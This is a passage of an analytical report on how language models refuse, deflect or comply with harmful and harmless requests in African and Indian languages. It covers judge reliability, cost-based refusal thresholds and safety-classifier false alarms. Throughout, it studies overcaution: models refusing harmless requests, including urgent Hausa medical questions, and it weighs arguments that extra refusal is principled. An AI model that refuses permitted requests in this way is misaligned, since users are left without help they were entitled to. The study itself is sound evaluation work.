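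These are the rates for harmful requests, in per cent, with English before the arrow and the average of six African languages after it. The averages leave out isiXhosa because some results are missing.

| Model | Refused | Deflected | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 models | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 | 15.8 → 17.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3 → 17.8 | 3.8 → 44.1 | 39.9 → 38.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 | 5.8 → 9.3 |
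| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.7 → 78.1 | 3.4 → 10.3 | 17.9 → 11.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.8 → 75.5 | 9.1 → 8.9 | 26.1 → 15.6 |

On average, refusal falls by about 15 points and deflection rises by nearly as much. GPT-3.5 is the extreme case, refusing less than a third as often in African languages as in English. Someone who looked only at harmful compliance would still conclude that it is about as safe in both. The newer GPT-5.2 deflects far less, as one would expect if deflection comes mostly from poor language skills.

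Deflection is an imperfect measure of misunderstanding, though. Gemini-3.1-Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, a language it certainly understands. The instructions to GPT-4.1 define a deflected reply as "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive", so a model that understands a dangerous request and changes the subject gets the same label as one that did not understand it. The increase in deflection from English to another language is therefore a better sign of misunderstanding than the rate in that language alone, provided that deliberate evasion is about equally common in both.

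### Amharic and the cost of its script

Amharic has an unusually high deflection rate for the amount of text available in it. *TukaBench* suggests that its script, Ge'ez, may be the cause, since no other language in the study uses it. Current models split text in Ge'ez into many more tokens than text in Latin script, so each token carries less meaning, which may make the request harder to follow.

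If the script were the main cause, Amharic should do badly on all three sets of requests. Averaging the published deflection rates of nine models gives a different picture:

| Harmful requests | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Adapted to African settings | 7.0% | 14.7% | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| Newly written | 7.7% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 37.5% |

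On the plain translations, models deflect slightly less in Amharic than in Hausa, which uses Latin letters. Nearly all of Amharic's disadvantage comes from the requests with local content, especially the newly written ones. Token count could still contribute if those requests are longer or contain names that split into many tokens. Models may also know less about Ethiopian institutions, or the Amharic versions may be clumsier. A single annotator per language corrected and adapted 293 of the 343 newly written requests, so one person's habits could affect the results for a whole language.

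Results for other languages are also evidence against script as a general explanation. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026), models understood Igbo worst, even though it uses Latin letters. The commercial models correctly summarised 73.5% of requests in Igbo, compared with 94.7% in Lao, which has its own script.

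### Harmless requests and an implausible refusal rate

*TukaBench* also has 100 harmless requests in each language, which are more relevant to extra refusals. On average, the eight models with published results deflected 12.6% of these requests in English and 27.9% in the six African languages. The share they answered fell from 39.6% to 32.5%.

The average refusal rate for harmless requests falls from 47.8% in English to 39.6% in the African languages. Of the 48 pairings of a model with an African language, only nine have a higher rate than the same model in English. The pattern varies by model, and with 100 requests per language, many of the differences could be due to chance. Still, these results differ greatly from the consistent increase that Garg and colleagues found in Indian languages.

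The English figures are more puzzling. GPT-5.2 apparently refused 72% of the harmless English requests and answered only 16%. The researchers suggest that models react to alarming words and ignore the sentence around them. The requests make this more likely because each one resembles a harmful request. For example, one is for a guide to getting an edge in online exams, and its harmful counterpart is for a way to cheat in them.

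However, this seems unlikely to account for a rate of 72%. Garg and colleagues found rates below 3% in English, although their requests were much more ordinary. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o and Grok-3 refused harmless prompts least often of all the models they tested on IndicSafe, a South Asian benchmark. On *TukaBench*, the same two models have English rates of 45% and 32%, respectively.

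Some apparent refusals of harmless requests may be grading errors. The published instructions to GPT-4.1 describe every user request as harmful and define compliance as producing the harmful content the user asked for. A good answer to a harmless question contains no such content, so none of the three labels fits it. The appendix is meant to document every prompt in the project, and it has no separate instructions for harmless requests. If the researchers used the same instructions for those requests, GPT-4.1 may have marked many helpful answers as refused or deflected.

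Native speakers checked only replies to harmful requests, so this error can't be corrected for. An error of the same size in every language would leave the comparison between languages roughly intact, and the rise in deflection may well be real. But the benchmark's benign refusal rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often these models refuse ordinary users' requests.

### Refusal and failure in small and large models

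Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension directly. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. Each request named a web page that the models could fetch before answering. In a separate test without the web tool, the models had to summarise each request in one English sentence, and GPT-4o checked whether the summary captured the goal. A second automatic grader sorted the non-harmful answers from the main experiment into genuine refusals, failures to produce a usable answer, and answers that were partly harmful after all.

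The first number in each cell is the percentage of requests that the models summarised correctly, and the second is the percentage of non-harmful answers that were genuine refusals.

| Language | Four open models, 3–14B | Two open models, 27–31B | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2 / 70.1 | 99.7 / 72.9 | 99.8 / 90.9 |
| Chinese | 93.6 / 60.8 | 98.5 / 71.4 | 98.9 / 81.6 |
| Hindi | 82.3 / 47.9 | 95.1 / 78.0 | 97.8 / 92.2 |
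| Haitian Creole | 48.4 / 42.1 | 83.4 / 81.2 | 91.8 / 85.5 |
| Swahili | 44.0 / 43.6 | 78.2 / 66.3 | 90.8 / 82.4 |
| Lao | 27.1 / 23.3 | 92.9 / 73.6 | 94.7 / 88.2 |
| Igbo | 10.0 / 27.3 | 60.1 / 55.2 | 73.5 / 65.6 |

Small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) genuinely refused less often in languages they understood less well. Refusals made up 70.1% of their non-harmful answers in English but 23.3% in Lao, where most of the other non-harmful answers were unusable. In the larger models, refusal was the most common category in every language, but it was clearly less common in Igbo, where even the commercial models gave no usable answer in 27.8% of the audited cases.

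Small models refused almost as often in the four lower-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole) as in English, despite the falling percentages. Refusals made up an estimated 25.7% of all their answers in English and 24.1% in the other four languages. Failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, and harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. If answers were labelled only as harmful or safe, the failures would count as safe, and these models would seem almost 12 points safer in the lower-resource languages without refusing any more often.

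The best evidence that incomprehension causes this comes from matching the two tests request by request. Nawal and colleagues excluded requests to reproduce copyrighted text, since a model can copy a page without understanding why. On the lower-resource requests that the small models had understood, the proportion of harmful answers was about the same as for the English versions (71.0% against 67.9%). The models appeared safer only on the requests they had not understood, where the proportion fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages.

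Some models also declined to fetch the page, which could easily be mistaken for caution. In Lao and Haitian Creole, every such reply from the commercial models that contained any text was a genuine refusal, compared with only about a fifth of those from Qwen-2.5-3B, the smallest of the Qwen models. In most of its other replies, Qwen-2.5-3B misunderstood the request or said it couldn't read the language. Saying so is at least candid, and is closer to a sensible abstention than to a failure.

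No person checked the categories, so they are less certain than the percentages make them look. The grader also counted vague, general answers as failures, although a model may give a vague answer on purpose to avoid helping. Such answers made up 7% to 29% of the small models' non-harmful answers outside English, depending on the language. Model size also does not fully explain the share of refusals. Among the 27–31B models, refusals made up 86.9% of Qwen-3.5-27B's non-harmful answers and 30.3% of Gemma-4-31B's.

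### How well automatic judges read these languages

Nearly all of these labels come from language models, which may struggle with Amharic for the same reasons as the models they are grading. To check this, the *TukaBench* researchers had three native speakers per language label 1,500 replies from five models, 250 in each of six languages. They compared the majority label with the automatic one:

| Language | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | Deflected, according to native speakers |
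|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 63.2% |

Automatic labels agree least with native speakers where deflection is most common, so they are least reliable where researchers most need them. A better judge doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with the native speakers somewhat more often on average than GPT-4.1 did (69.5% and 68.2%, against 65.1%), but neither got above 63% in Amharic.

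GPT-4.1's labelling errors probably make models look more cautious than they are. Across the five models, native speakers labelled 34.9% of the replies as refusals. For the same models and languages, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 65.9% as refusals over the full set of harmful requests. The native speakers saw only 50 requests per language, and these may have been harder than the rest, so the whole gap can't be attributed to GPT-4.1's errors. Those errors could explain all of it only if nearly every disagreement was over a reply that GPT-4.1 labelled a refusal and the native speaker did not. Still, native speakers would probably label some of the refusals in the larger results as deflection or compliance.

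People also find these replies hard to label. In Amharic, the three native speakers each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 replies. The researchers say they excluded such ties, but the published percentages account for all 250 replies, so the ties seem to have ended up in one of the categories. If all 36 were among the deflections, removing them would lower the Amharic figure from 63% to 57%, which is still very high.

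Nawal and colleagues had native speakers check their harmfulness labels only in English, Chinese and Hindi. For the other languages, they machine-translated replies into English and had the judge label them again. The two labels matched for 72% to 95% of replies, depending on the language and experiment. This shows that labels usually stay the same after translation, but they could still be wrong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which reports a ten-language testing exercise, concludes that automatic judges are a promising baseline but still need human oversight, especially when the harm is subtle.

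### Why another audit found so little incomprehension

These rates are much higher than in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, which found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Much of the difference comes from the choice of languages. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Amharic, Igbo or Yoruba, where deflection is worst. In *TukaBench*, native speakers classed 4% of Grok-4's Swahili replies as deflected and 72% of its Amharic ones.

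The deflection rate also depends on the type of request. Zhang and colleagues used requests translated from English, which are also the easiest set in *TukaBench*. Grok-4.3 deflected 3% of the Swahili requests in that set, compared with 9% of those adapted to African settings. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 1.8% for Grok in Swahili, so the two studies nearly agree where they overlap in language, model family and type of request.

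The two studies also define incomprehension differently. Zhang and colleagues told their grader to report it only if the model said it couldn't read the text, asked for a translation, answered in an unrelated language or was clearly off topic because of a language barrier. Any engagement with the content counted as genuine. The muddled advice on studying for exams might well count as genuine under that definition, but it would be a deflection under the broader one in *TukaBench*. In English, where incomprehension should be close to zero, 0.6% of Grok's replies met the narrow definition and 3% to 8%, depending on the version, met the broad one.

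The audit covered only commercial models. Nawal and colleagues found the most severe failures in open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Dahir's Somali study used open models of similar size. Incomprehension is therefore a minor factor when a strong commercial model reads translated Swahili, but it is a major factor for small open models in almost any low-resource language and for many models in Amharic and Igbo.

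### Misreadings that end in an explicit refusal

Much of what a two-way label records as safe is off-target text, but the extra refusals of harmless requests in Indian languages were mostly explicit. Incomprehension could explain those refusals only if the model misread the requests and then explicitly declined them, as in the hypothetical Python example. A separate label for deflection doesn't detect this, because the model explicitly refuses, even though it has misunderstood the request.

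Gemma-3-27B had the largest increase in refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages. In African languages it also refused more harmful requests than in English, and its deflection rate stayed at about 9%. It doesn't seem to misunderstand requests more often outside English, at least not visibly. *TukaBench* has no published results for Gemma-3-27B on harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the model also over-refuses in Hausa or Yoruba.

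Poor comprehension doesn't always lead a model to decline. Nawal and colleagues also asked eight of their models for harmless summaries of the same web pages. The small models fetched the page for 97.2% of these requests in English and 93.7% in Igbo, although they had understood only a tenth of the harmful Igbo requests. They may have needed only the web address to know what to do, so this is weak evidence about ordinary questions. A stronger test would be to have models write English summaries of harmless requests, then check whether they mostly refuse the ones they summarised wrongly.

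## The case that refusing more is a sound response to uncertainty

A shop assistant who catches only half of a question about mixing two cleaning products may sensibly decline to answer, even though the customer probably just wants to clean a bath. A similar argument could justify a language model refusing more in Kannada than in English. If the model reads Kannada less reliably, it will more often be unsure whether a request is harmful. If helping with a harmful request is also far worse than refusing a harmless one, it would be reasonable to accept the extra refusals for the sake of safety.

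### Weighing the two mistakes

This argument rests on the theory of what researchers now call selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to label an input. In one version of the theory, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) set out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, errors and rejections each carry a penalty, and the system rejects an input when the expected penalty for its best guess is higher than the penalty for rejecting.

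A chatbot's choice differs in one respect, because refusing a harmful request is the right outcome and costs nothing. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the model can tell from the text. C_harm is the cost of answering a harmful request and C_refuse is the cost of refusing a harmless one. Then:

expected cost of answering = p × C_harm

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × C_refuse

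Refusing is cheaper when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

p > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_harm)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general threshold for two-way decisions, which applies to the choice between answering and refusing. If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. It should therefore refuse a request that is 90% likely to be harmless. Elkan's example is a bank, which can be right to block a large card payment even if the payment is most likely legitimate.

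To apply the rule, a system only needs to determine which side of the threshold an input is on, not a precise probability, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the threshold is 9%, a model that can't distinguish a 30% chance of harm from a 60% chance can still determine that it should refuse.

### What weaker evidence does to the best policy

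Poor comprehension changes the probabilities that go into this rule. Suppose again that harmfulness scores follow normal distributions with a spread of 1. In English, the average harmful request scores 2 points higher than the average harmless one. In the other language, the gap is only 1 point. The model uses Bayes' rule to combine each request's score with the true share of requests that are harmful, and refuses when the resulting probability of harm is above the refusal threshold.

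These are the refusal rates that keep the total cost as low as possible when a wrongful refusal costs 1. English is before the arrow and the other language after it:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Cost of answering a harmful one | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 93% → 92% | 29% → 66% |
| 2% | 10 | 58% → 14% | 3.6% → 1.8% |
| 2% | 200 | 96% → 97% | 38% → 82% |

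When 20% of requests are harmful, the result fits the argument for extra refusals. The model refuses more than twice as many harmless requests in the language it reads less well, which lets it still catch 92% of the harmful ones. When only 2% are harmful and errors are weighted the same way, the best policy is to refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

Suppose the model couldn't read the language at all. The probability that any given request was harmful would then be the overall share of harmful requests. If that share is 20%, which is above the 9% threshold, the model should refuse everything, and if it is 2%, the model should answer everything (ignoring the quality of the answers). Weaker evidence moves the best policy towards one of these extremes, and the share of harmful requests determines which.

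Uncertainty therefore justifies more refusal only when harm is common enough or severe enough. If 2% of requests are harmful and the model cannot tell which, refusing is better only if answering a harmful request is more than 49 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That may be true of requests about making weapons, but it seems unlikely for most others.

The signal-detection numbers give the same result in general form. The best threshold is

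c = ln(k) / d′

where k is the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the cost of answering a harmful request, multiplied by the number of harmless requests for every harmful one. In the 20% case, k is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4, so c is −0.46 in English and −0.92 in the other language. Halving the separation doubles the threshold's distance from the midpoint, in whichever direction it already leaned. There is a small exception to the pattern in the refusal rates. Even when harm is rare, a slight loss of separation can raise harmless refusals a little, but in the 2% case with a cost of 10 they never go above 3.7%.

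Even the best refusal threshold does little to make up for poorer comprehension. In the 20% case, the average loss per request is 0.38 in English. In the other language, it is 0.72 if the model keeps its English threshold and 0.69 if it switches to the best one. Teaching the model to read the language properly would reduce the loss by about nine times as much as adjusting the threshold.

### What principled caution predicts

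The cost rule adds further predictions to the three marks of principled caution. The extra refusals should be concentrated on subjects where harmful requests are common, such as poisons, and should become less frequent as the model's Kannada improves. If a model leans towards answering requests written in English (c above 0), weaker evidence alone should make it lean further towards answering.

The four models in the Indic study did the opposite. In English, all of them leaned towards answering, and c was lower for all of them in Kannada. By the formula, Gemma-3-27B's refusal rates could be optimal in both languages only if the odds of harm, weighted by its severity, were about 20 times as high in Kannada. For Qwen3-32B, they would need to be a little over twice as high. These estimates are rough, because they assume normally distributed scores and depend on a handful of English refusals.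 But a 20-fold difference is hard to justify when the requests are translations of each other.

A model could also apply the cost rule correctly and still refuse too much, because it overestimates how common harmful requests are. Elkan shows that a classifier's probabilities are accurate only for the mix of examples it learned from, and explains how to correct them for a different mix. Suppose half the examples in a model's safety training were harmful, but only 2% of real requests are. A request that the model rates as 50% likely to be harmful would then be only 2% likely to be harmful.

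This error matters most where the evidence is weakest, because a model that can't learn much from the text has to rely on its prior expectation. If the model in the worked example wrongly believed that half of all requests were harmful, sound reasoning from that belief would lead it to mistakenly refuse 56% of harmless requests in English and 96% in the other language.

### Refusing because the language itself is unfamiliar

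The argument so far depends on the model being able to judge how uncertain it is about each request. A defender of extra refusals could reply that this is too much to expect. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a system to decline. In ambiguity rejection, the input is of a familiar kind, but the system can't reliably tell which answer is right. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training data for the system's prediction to be trustworthy. A request in Kannada could easily be novel in this sense even if its meaning is clear to a Kannada speaker.

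In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train a second model to withhold predictions whose confidence scores are unreliable. In their main example, a model estimates patients' risk of lung cancer, and the goal is for its estimates to match actual rates, so that 70% of patients given a 70% risk develop the disease. A language model might be 95% confident about a Kannada request without good grounds, because its confidence was only ever accurate in English.

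This is a respectable reason for refusing some requests on the basis of language alone, so refusing Kannada requests fairly evenly isn't necessarily irrational. It is a crude form of caution, though, because it turns away requests that the model would have handled well. It also has to pass the same test of whether the harm it prevents outweighs the help it withholds. If nearly all Kannada requests are harmless, not knowing which ones the model has misread doesn't justify treating them as dangerous.

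### Hedging when answers are more likely to be wrong

A separate argument for caution applies even to plainly harmless requests. If a model's medical answers are more likely to be wrong in Yoruba than in English, it should express more doubt in Yoruba, in proportion to the difference in error rates.

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B diagnosed 80% of cases correctly from descriptions in standard English and 60% from the same descriptions in Yoruba-inflected English. Its error rate doubled, which would justify about twice as much hedging. But the test had only 20 cases, so the gap is four diagnoses, and the descriptions were still in a kind of English. The 28.9-point loss in Zulu on *HealMed* is better evidence that medical accuracy can fall this far in a low-resource language.

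Attaching the same warning to every Yoruba reply would not be proportionate hedging. Llama's answers were still right 60% of the time, and a warning on all of them doesn't help the user find the wrong ones.

Having a model reply in English doesn't make its answers much more reliable. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked eight models questions about Nigeria in Nigerian languages but told them to answer in English. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 points for Yoruba and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. The paper concludes that the models lack the relevant knowledge. They may also have misread the questions, which were still in Nigerian languages. In both cases the answer is likely to be wrong, and the user needs to know that.

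The right amount of hedging also depends on the model. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models that can run on a local computer and one leading commercial model on matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for correct, 1 for partially correct, 0 for wrong or unintelligible and −1 for harmful.

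The small models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Heavy hedging on medical questions in Hausa is therefore well justified for a small model, but much less so for the commercial one. A single rule for caution in Hausa would be too weak for the small models or too strong for the commercial one.

Gabriel and colleagues also found that some of the small models' Hausa answers were fluent, confident and wrong. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a major cause of drug resistance, so a confident "yes" is much worse than a refusal.

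The study is small, with 128 answers, and the raters had no clinical training. The second rater put the small models' Hausa average at 0.18, slightly above zero, but the two raters agreed that the commercial model was far better.

### A confidence threshold for answers

The rule that a model should be surer before answering when a mistake would be worse applies to wrong answers as well as to harmful requests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose adding an instruction to tests that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points when t is 75% and 9 when t is 90%. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t.

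Under this rule, one threshold can serve every language, because the probability already reflects the language's effect on accuracy. Suppose a model estimates that it has an 85% chance of being right about a drug in English and a 65% chance in Yoruba. With a threshold of 75%, it would answer in English and decline to answer in Yoruba. The rule works only if answers the model rates at 65% are right equally often in both languages.

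### Abstention across African languages

A single threshold is not the best choice when the same confidence score is more reliable for some inputs than for others. The engineering paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. Vangala and Navya (2026) apply a similar idea to languages in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*.

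They trained one small classifier to sort news in 16 languages used in Africa into seven topics, and another to sort tweets in 12 languages by sentiment. Both are simple statistical models that run on one ordinary processor core. Each can label an item or pass it to a person. They aimed to keep wrong automatic labels to at most 10% of all items. They used this limit instead of explicit costs, which are often hard to set. Franc and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts the predictions with the lowest expected cost and rejects the rest.

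Vangala and Navya set the threshold with split conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples that the classifier didn't see in training, known as calibration examples. They score each example by subtracting the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of examples.

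With 99 examples, that is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.7, which means the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.3 in at least 90 of the 99 examples. For each new article, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If politics gets 0.62 and business gets 0.33, both are on the list and the article goes to a person. If politics gets 0.85, it is the only label on the list and the system applies it. An article with an empty list also goes to a person.

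The method guarantees that the correct label is on the list at least 90% of the time, as long as the new articles come from the same source as the calibration examples. This percentage is called coverage. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are poor, although a poor classifier will send more articles to a person.

When Vangala and Navya pooled the calibration examples from all languages, news coverage was 90.2% overall but only 77.5% in Somali. The pooled threshold mostly reflected languages in which the classifier was confident, so it was too lenient for Somali. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought every language to between 89.1% and 91.0%, without any retraining. For Somali news, the two approaches compare as follows:

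| | Pooled threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label on the list | 77.5% | about 90% |
| Articles sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic labels that are correct | 79.5% | 94.4% |

This is principled abstention, in that the system abstains more in Somali because it makes more mistakes there. Across languages, the share of items it sends to a person closely follows its error rate. It sends fewer than 8% of Nigerian Pidgin articles to a person, and fewer than 5% of those in Amharic and Yoruba, so a shortage of text in a language does not by itself justify abstaining more. The classifier is much less accurate on tweets, and the system sends 84.7% of Amharic tweets to a person.

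The method probably sends more Somali articles to a person (42.9%) than its stated aim requires. Since 94.4% of the automatic labels are correct, only about 3% of all Somali articles get a wrong automatic label, although the limit was 10%. The method controls how often the correct label is missing from the list, including for articles that go to a person anyway. A rule that controlled wrong automatic labels directly could send fewer articles to a person.

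Setting a separate threshold for each language takes few calibration examples. With just 20, coverage was about right on average, but it varied with the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to about 3 points with 100 examples and 2 with 200, so Vangala and Navya recommend using 100 to 200 per language.

Separate thresholds were most needed for languages the classifier had never seen. With the pooled threshold, the tweet classifier labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets itself and got only 33.8% of those right, about the same as guessing among three options. With a threshold set on Oromo examples, it sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person.

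Even a threshold calibrated on the right language can fail if the calibration examples come from a different source than the text it is applied to. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official batch of tweets and tested them on another, coverage in Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%.

Language models have a similar problem even in English. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-14B how confident it had to be before answering trivia questions. It still answered 79% of them, and 43% of those answers were wrong. They then trained a separate selector to predict whether each answer was right. Averaged over two thresholds, the selector accepted 31% of the answers, and only 14.5% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, so it scored worse than never answering. Models can be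 made to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, but a model is unlikely to do this well in Somali just because it does so in English.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that abstaining when in doubt often helps less where a model is weakest. They tested classifiers on five datasets, mostly of images. As they raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy on the remaining predictions rose reliably, but accuracy for the worst-served group often rose little, and in one dataset it fell.

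One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain, so the classifier learned to detect the drain. It then did badly on patients who had the fluid but no drain, who most need a diagnosis. Abstention barely helped these patients, because the classifier was confident when it missed their illness.

Jones and colleagues also explain that, for many common distributions of confidence, raising the confidence threshold for answering improves a group's accuracy if the model was already right at least half the time in that group, and lowers it otherwise. In a language where a model is usually wrong, answering more selectively could therefore raise the proportion of wrong answers among those it still gives.

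The Somali results show the same kind of failure under a pooled threshold, although the groups in this study weren't languages. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) offers a partial remedy by proving that abstention improves performance in every group if the classifier meets a condition called sufficiency, which roughly means that a given confidence score implies the same chance of being right in each group. Separate thresholds are a simpler remedy.

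Both remedies make the answers more reliable but don't make the service equal. With a separate threshold for Somali, the news classifier is as trustworthy in Somali as in other languages, but it passes more than four in ten Somali articles to a person. Jones and colleagues found that abstention worked best when models were already about equally accurate for every group. Vangala and Navya reach a similar conclusion and advise collecting more training data when the deferral rate is high.

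### A chatbot's refusal usually leads nowhere

In the African-language study, someone reads every article that the classifier doesn't label. Researchers who study abstention often assume a similar fallback, such as a doctor who looks at the X-ray when the model abstains. But when a chatbot refuses a question, usually nobody else is there to answer it. The user may try another website, ask a friend, or go without an answer.

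This makes refusing more harmful and therefore raises the threshold. If a wrongful refusal does 5 units of harm instead of 1, and answering a harmful request still does 10, the threshold rises from 9% to 33%. If 20% of requests are harmful, that share is now below the threshold, so weaker evidence favours answering. In the worked example, the best policy in the weaker language would refuse 12% of harmless requests instead of 66%. The case for extra refusals can therefore disappear without the requests becoming less dangerous.

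Speakers of low-resource languages may well have fewer alternatives, because less text exists in their language and, in some places, experts are scarce. Gabriel and colleagues chose small models for their Hausa study because these are what people can run where clinicians are few and the internet is unreliable. One of their questions describes a child with malaria who can't drink and needs immediate referral to a hospital. Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate of the small models in Hausa, often refused to answer Hausa questions.

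The two raters initially disagreed about whether a useless reply in an emergency was itself harmful. Gabriel and colleagues decided that it was, since the person still doesn't learn that they need urgent help. On that view, refusing can be more dangerous than answering. It is also often unnecessary, because a model that understands only a few words about a sick child can still say that the child should see a doctor at once.

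### Asking may be cheaper than refusing

The earlier rule compares only answering and refusing, but a model can also ask the user what they meant. Suppose that asking is a fifth as bad as a wrongful refusal, and that the reply settles whether the request is harmful. If answering a harmful request is still ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, asking is better than answering when the chance of harm is above 2%, and better than refusing when it is below 80%. The model should then refuse outright only above 80%, compared with 9% when it could only answer or refuse.

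The user's reply to a clarifying question may not settle the matter. A question such as "Do you mean stopping a computer program?" can clear up a misreading, but someone with bad intentions can say yes. A model with poor Kannada may also write an unclear question or misunderstand the reply. Asking is therefore most useful when the model can identify roughly which words it is unsure of, and the uncertainty is about the meaning of the request rather than the user's intentions.

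A model is more likely to misread a request in a low-resource language, but once it has understood the words, the user's intentions are no harder to guess in Kannada than in English. If uncertainty about the language were behind the extra refusals, a well-designed model would mostly respond by asking what the user meant, and would refuse only if the request still looked dangerous after the user replied.

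## The case that safety classifiers misjudge unfamiliar languages

A chat model can respond with a clarifying question when it is uncertain what a Kannada speaker meant, but a safety classifier can usually only label a request or reply as safe or unsafe. The application around it acts on that label, so a false alarm can produce a refusal even when the chat model would have answered.

### How a score becomes a block

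Developers can put a classifier before the chat model to read requests, or after it to read replies. Some do both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two open classifiers from the company Astroware that read only requests. Two other open families, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, can also judge replies. A classifier that reads replies can let through an alarming question that got a harmless answer, but in a language such as Kannada it has to judge text that the chat model may have written badly. If a developer uses both kinds and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless exchanges, together they wrongly block up to 4%.

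Many classifiers produce a probability of harm, and the application blocks anything above a threshold the operator chooses. A homework app for children might block at 0.2, and a tool for security researchers at 0.9. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each category of harm, but not for each language.

Users often can't tell whether a classifier or the chat model refused their request. An application can respond to a classifier's flag with a stock message such as "I can't help with that", which reads just like a refusal from the chat model. It can also send the request to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that requests flagged by its cybersecurity, biology and chemistry classifiers would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would be told. A study that counts refusals would miss false alarms handled this way, because they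 produce a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal.

### What makes a classifier raise false alarms

A threshold chosen on English examples works in another language only if the scores mean the same thing there. Research on general decision models, which choose between fixed options and report their confidence, suggests that the scores often don't. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), the threshold that kept errors within 5% was 0.52 in English but ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on US English that was meant to guarantee 95% reliability. For one multilingual model, the guarantee held in only one of 51 other language settings, Japanese.

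None of these were safety classifiers, but a safety classifier could easily make the same errors, raising false alarms in languages where its scores run high and missing harm where they run low. The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language, as was done to fix the Somali news classifier. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) recommends using a few hundred labelled examples per language to set these thresholds.

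Long texts may also cause more false alarms in languages that need more tokens for the same text. HaloGuard can split a long input into overlapping windows and flag the whole text if any window looks unsafe, so each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per window, a text that fills four windows would have up to a 4% chance of a false alarm. The same text in a language that needs twice as many tokens would fill about nine windows, for a chance of up to 9%. Astroware recommends this method mainly for monitoring after the fact, and has not measured whether the effect occurs.

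Classifiers can also rely on trigger words. If every training example that mentions chlorine gas is harmful, a classifier can learn to flag the phrase itself, and will then block someone who asks how to avoid making the gas while cleaning. This could well be worse in a language the classifier handles poorly, because it may detect the alarming noun but not the grammar that turns the sentence into a warning.

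Judging messages by their words also lets harm through when the wording is innocent. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message telling a child not to mention "our chats" to their mother. No list of dangerous words would catch this message, which is harmless from a sibling planning a surprise present but a warning sign from an unknown adult.

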